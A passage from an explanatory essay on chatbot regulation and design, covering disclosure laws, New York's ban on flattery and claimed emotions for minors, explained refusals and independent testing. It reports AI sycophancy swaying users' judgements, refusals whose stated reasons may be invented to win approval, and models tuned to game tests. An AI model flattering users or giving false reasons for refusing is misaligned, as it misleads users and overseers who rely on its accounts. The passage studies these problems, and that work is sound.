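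A verification button fits well with the case for warmth, because the chatbot can stay friendly while showing the evidence beside its answer. The main weakness is that about half of people won't use it unless they have to. Knor, Reiss and colleagues note in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that little is known about what prompts people to check AI answers. A required check would reach everyone, but it would soon become a nuisance if it applied to every trivial question, and a distressed person might give up. Developers could require it only for answers where a mistake would be dangerous, such as advice on doses.

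### Telling people that it is a machine

Most laws on chatbots take a simpler approach and require operators to tell people that they are talking to AI. These are the main duties of this kind that apply in December 2026:

| Place | Who benefits | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Everyone | Notice from the start of the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the system is AI |
| New York | All users of AI companions | Notice at the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
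| California | All users of companion chatbots | Notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human |
| California | Users the operator knows are under 18 | Notice in every case, with a reminder at least every three hours |
| Hawaii | Users of AI companions | Notice that they are communicating with AI |

The EU rule has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, calling a chatbot an "assistant" is too vague, and a chatbot must answer honestly if someone asks whether it is a machine. DLA Piper adds that companions and systems giving health advice may need to repeat the notice. Agents that deal with other people must also disclose whom they act for.

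New York's and California's rules are in *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) and *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025). Hawaii's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026) in July. Nine more states have passed companion chatbot laws that take effect in 2027, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve laws also require a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm.

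The Commission hopes that disclosure will help people calibrate their trust. Disclosure can help someone who believes they are talking to a person, as the participants in the WhatsApp experiment did, but only if the operator obeys the law, which fraudsters won't. It adds little for someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot, because the notice is the same on accurate and inaccurate systems. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, labelling a reply as AI-written did not make it less influential.

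Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who supports reminders, says in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) that people know they are using AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the attachment. That may be true of someone who talks to a companion all evening, but in the experiments on manner, people's judgements changed within minutes, long before a three-hour reminder would appear. A reminder could also feel like a rejection to a lonely user, though one every three hours leaves the rest of the conversation as warm as before.

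### Limiting claimed feelings and flattery

New York has gone further for children. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which the governor signed in October, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars operators from giving under-18s a chatbot that suggests it is human or has human emotions, implies a personal relationship with the user, makes emotional appeals, or engages in "flattery or sycophancy". Operators must check users' ages before offering these features to adults, and can face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

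The research supports the ban on sycophancy better than the ban on an AI claiming to have feelings, because in Cheng and colleagues' experiments agreement changed people's judgements and a warm style alone did not. The case for limiting claims of feelings is stronger if the aim is to prevent attachment or stop people from disclosing personal information, although Zhan and colleagues did not test those claims separately.

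This remedy conflicts most with the case for warmth. The law also forbids the chatbot from asking unsolicited questions about a young user's emotions, or using anything the user said about their health more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. A chatbot would apparently break the rule by mentioning a penicillin allergy that a 16-year-old had told it about the day before. It could still express concern when a user described a problem.

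The Business Council argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a lobbying statement against the bill, that the bill's definitions were too broad and would cover educational tools that help minors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, made a milder criticism, telling ABC News that the wording leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and illegal behaviour begins. Flattery is particularly hard to define because calling a student's essay good is sycophantic only if the essay is bad.

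### Refusals that give the real reason

If a chatbot gave its true reason for refusing, that would help people judge the refusal correctly. The woman with the tablets, for example, would know whether the chatbot needs more information or is only following a company rule.

In experiments, people were more satisfied with refusals that were explained, at least when refusals were rare. The participants could not check whether the explanations were true, so their ratings don't favour honest reasons over invented ones. People might even rate invented reasons higher, as Kim and Song's results on apologies suggest. A developer who trained refusals on users' approval could therefore get reasons that sound good but don't explain the refusals.

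Developers could test a model's stated reasons for refusing by changing whatever the refusal cites. If the stated reason is a missing blood pressure reading, they would supply one and see whether the model then answers. Repeating this across several hundred requests would give the share of stated reasons that predict what the model does, which developers could publish. They could run this test and still have the model word its refusals gently.

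### Publishing how systems behave

Published test results let people judge an AI by its recorded conduct rather than by their impression of its character. They can also show what no single conversation would, such as how differently GPT-5.6 Sol behaves in chat and as an agent. Users might not read the results, or might not change how much they rely on a system if they did. Journalists, regulators and companies choosing a product are more likely to read them, and could act on users' behalf.

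Results are more convincing when the developer doesn't control them, because a company's motive for letting its model flatter users is also a motive to make the model look good. An analysis for the California Legislature records that amendments to the state's 2025 companion chatbot law replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the reports are not due until July 2027. But ABC News reports that in September 2026 the governor signed legislation requiring developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to an independent audit. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes another bill signed that month, which makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

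Developers will train their models to do well on tests, so what the tests measure will affect how chatbots behave. If a test penalised only sycophancy, the easiest way to pass would be to make the model cold. Pulipaka and colleagues saw this trade-off when they told models to put accuracy first. Reporting sycophancy and coldness together would let buyers see whether a developer had made a chatbot more honest or just less kind.
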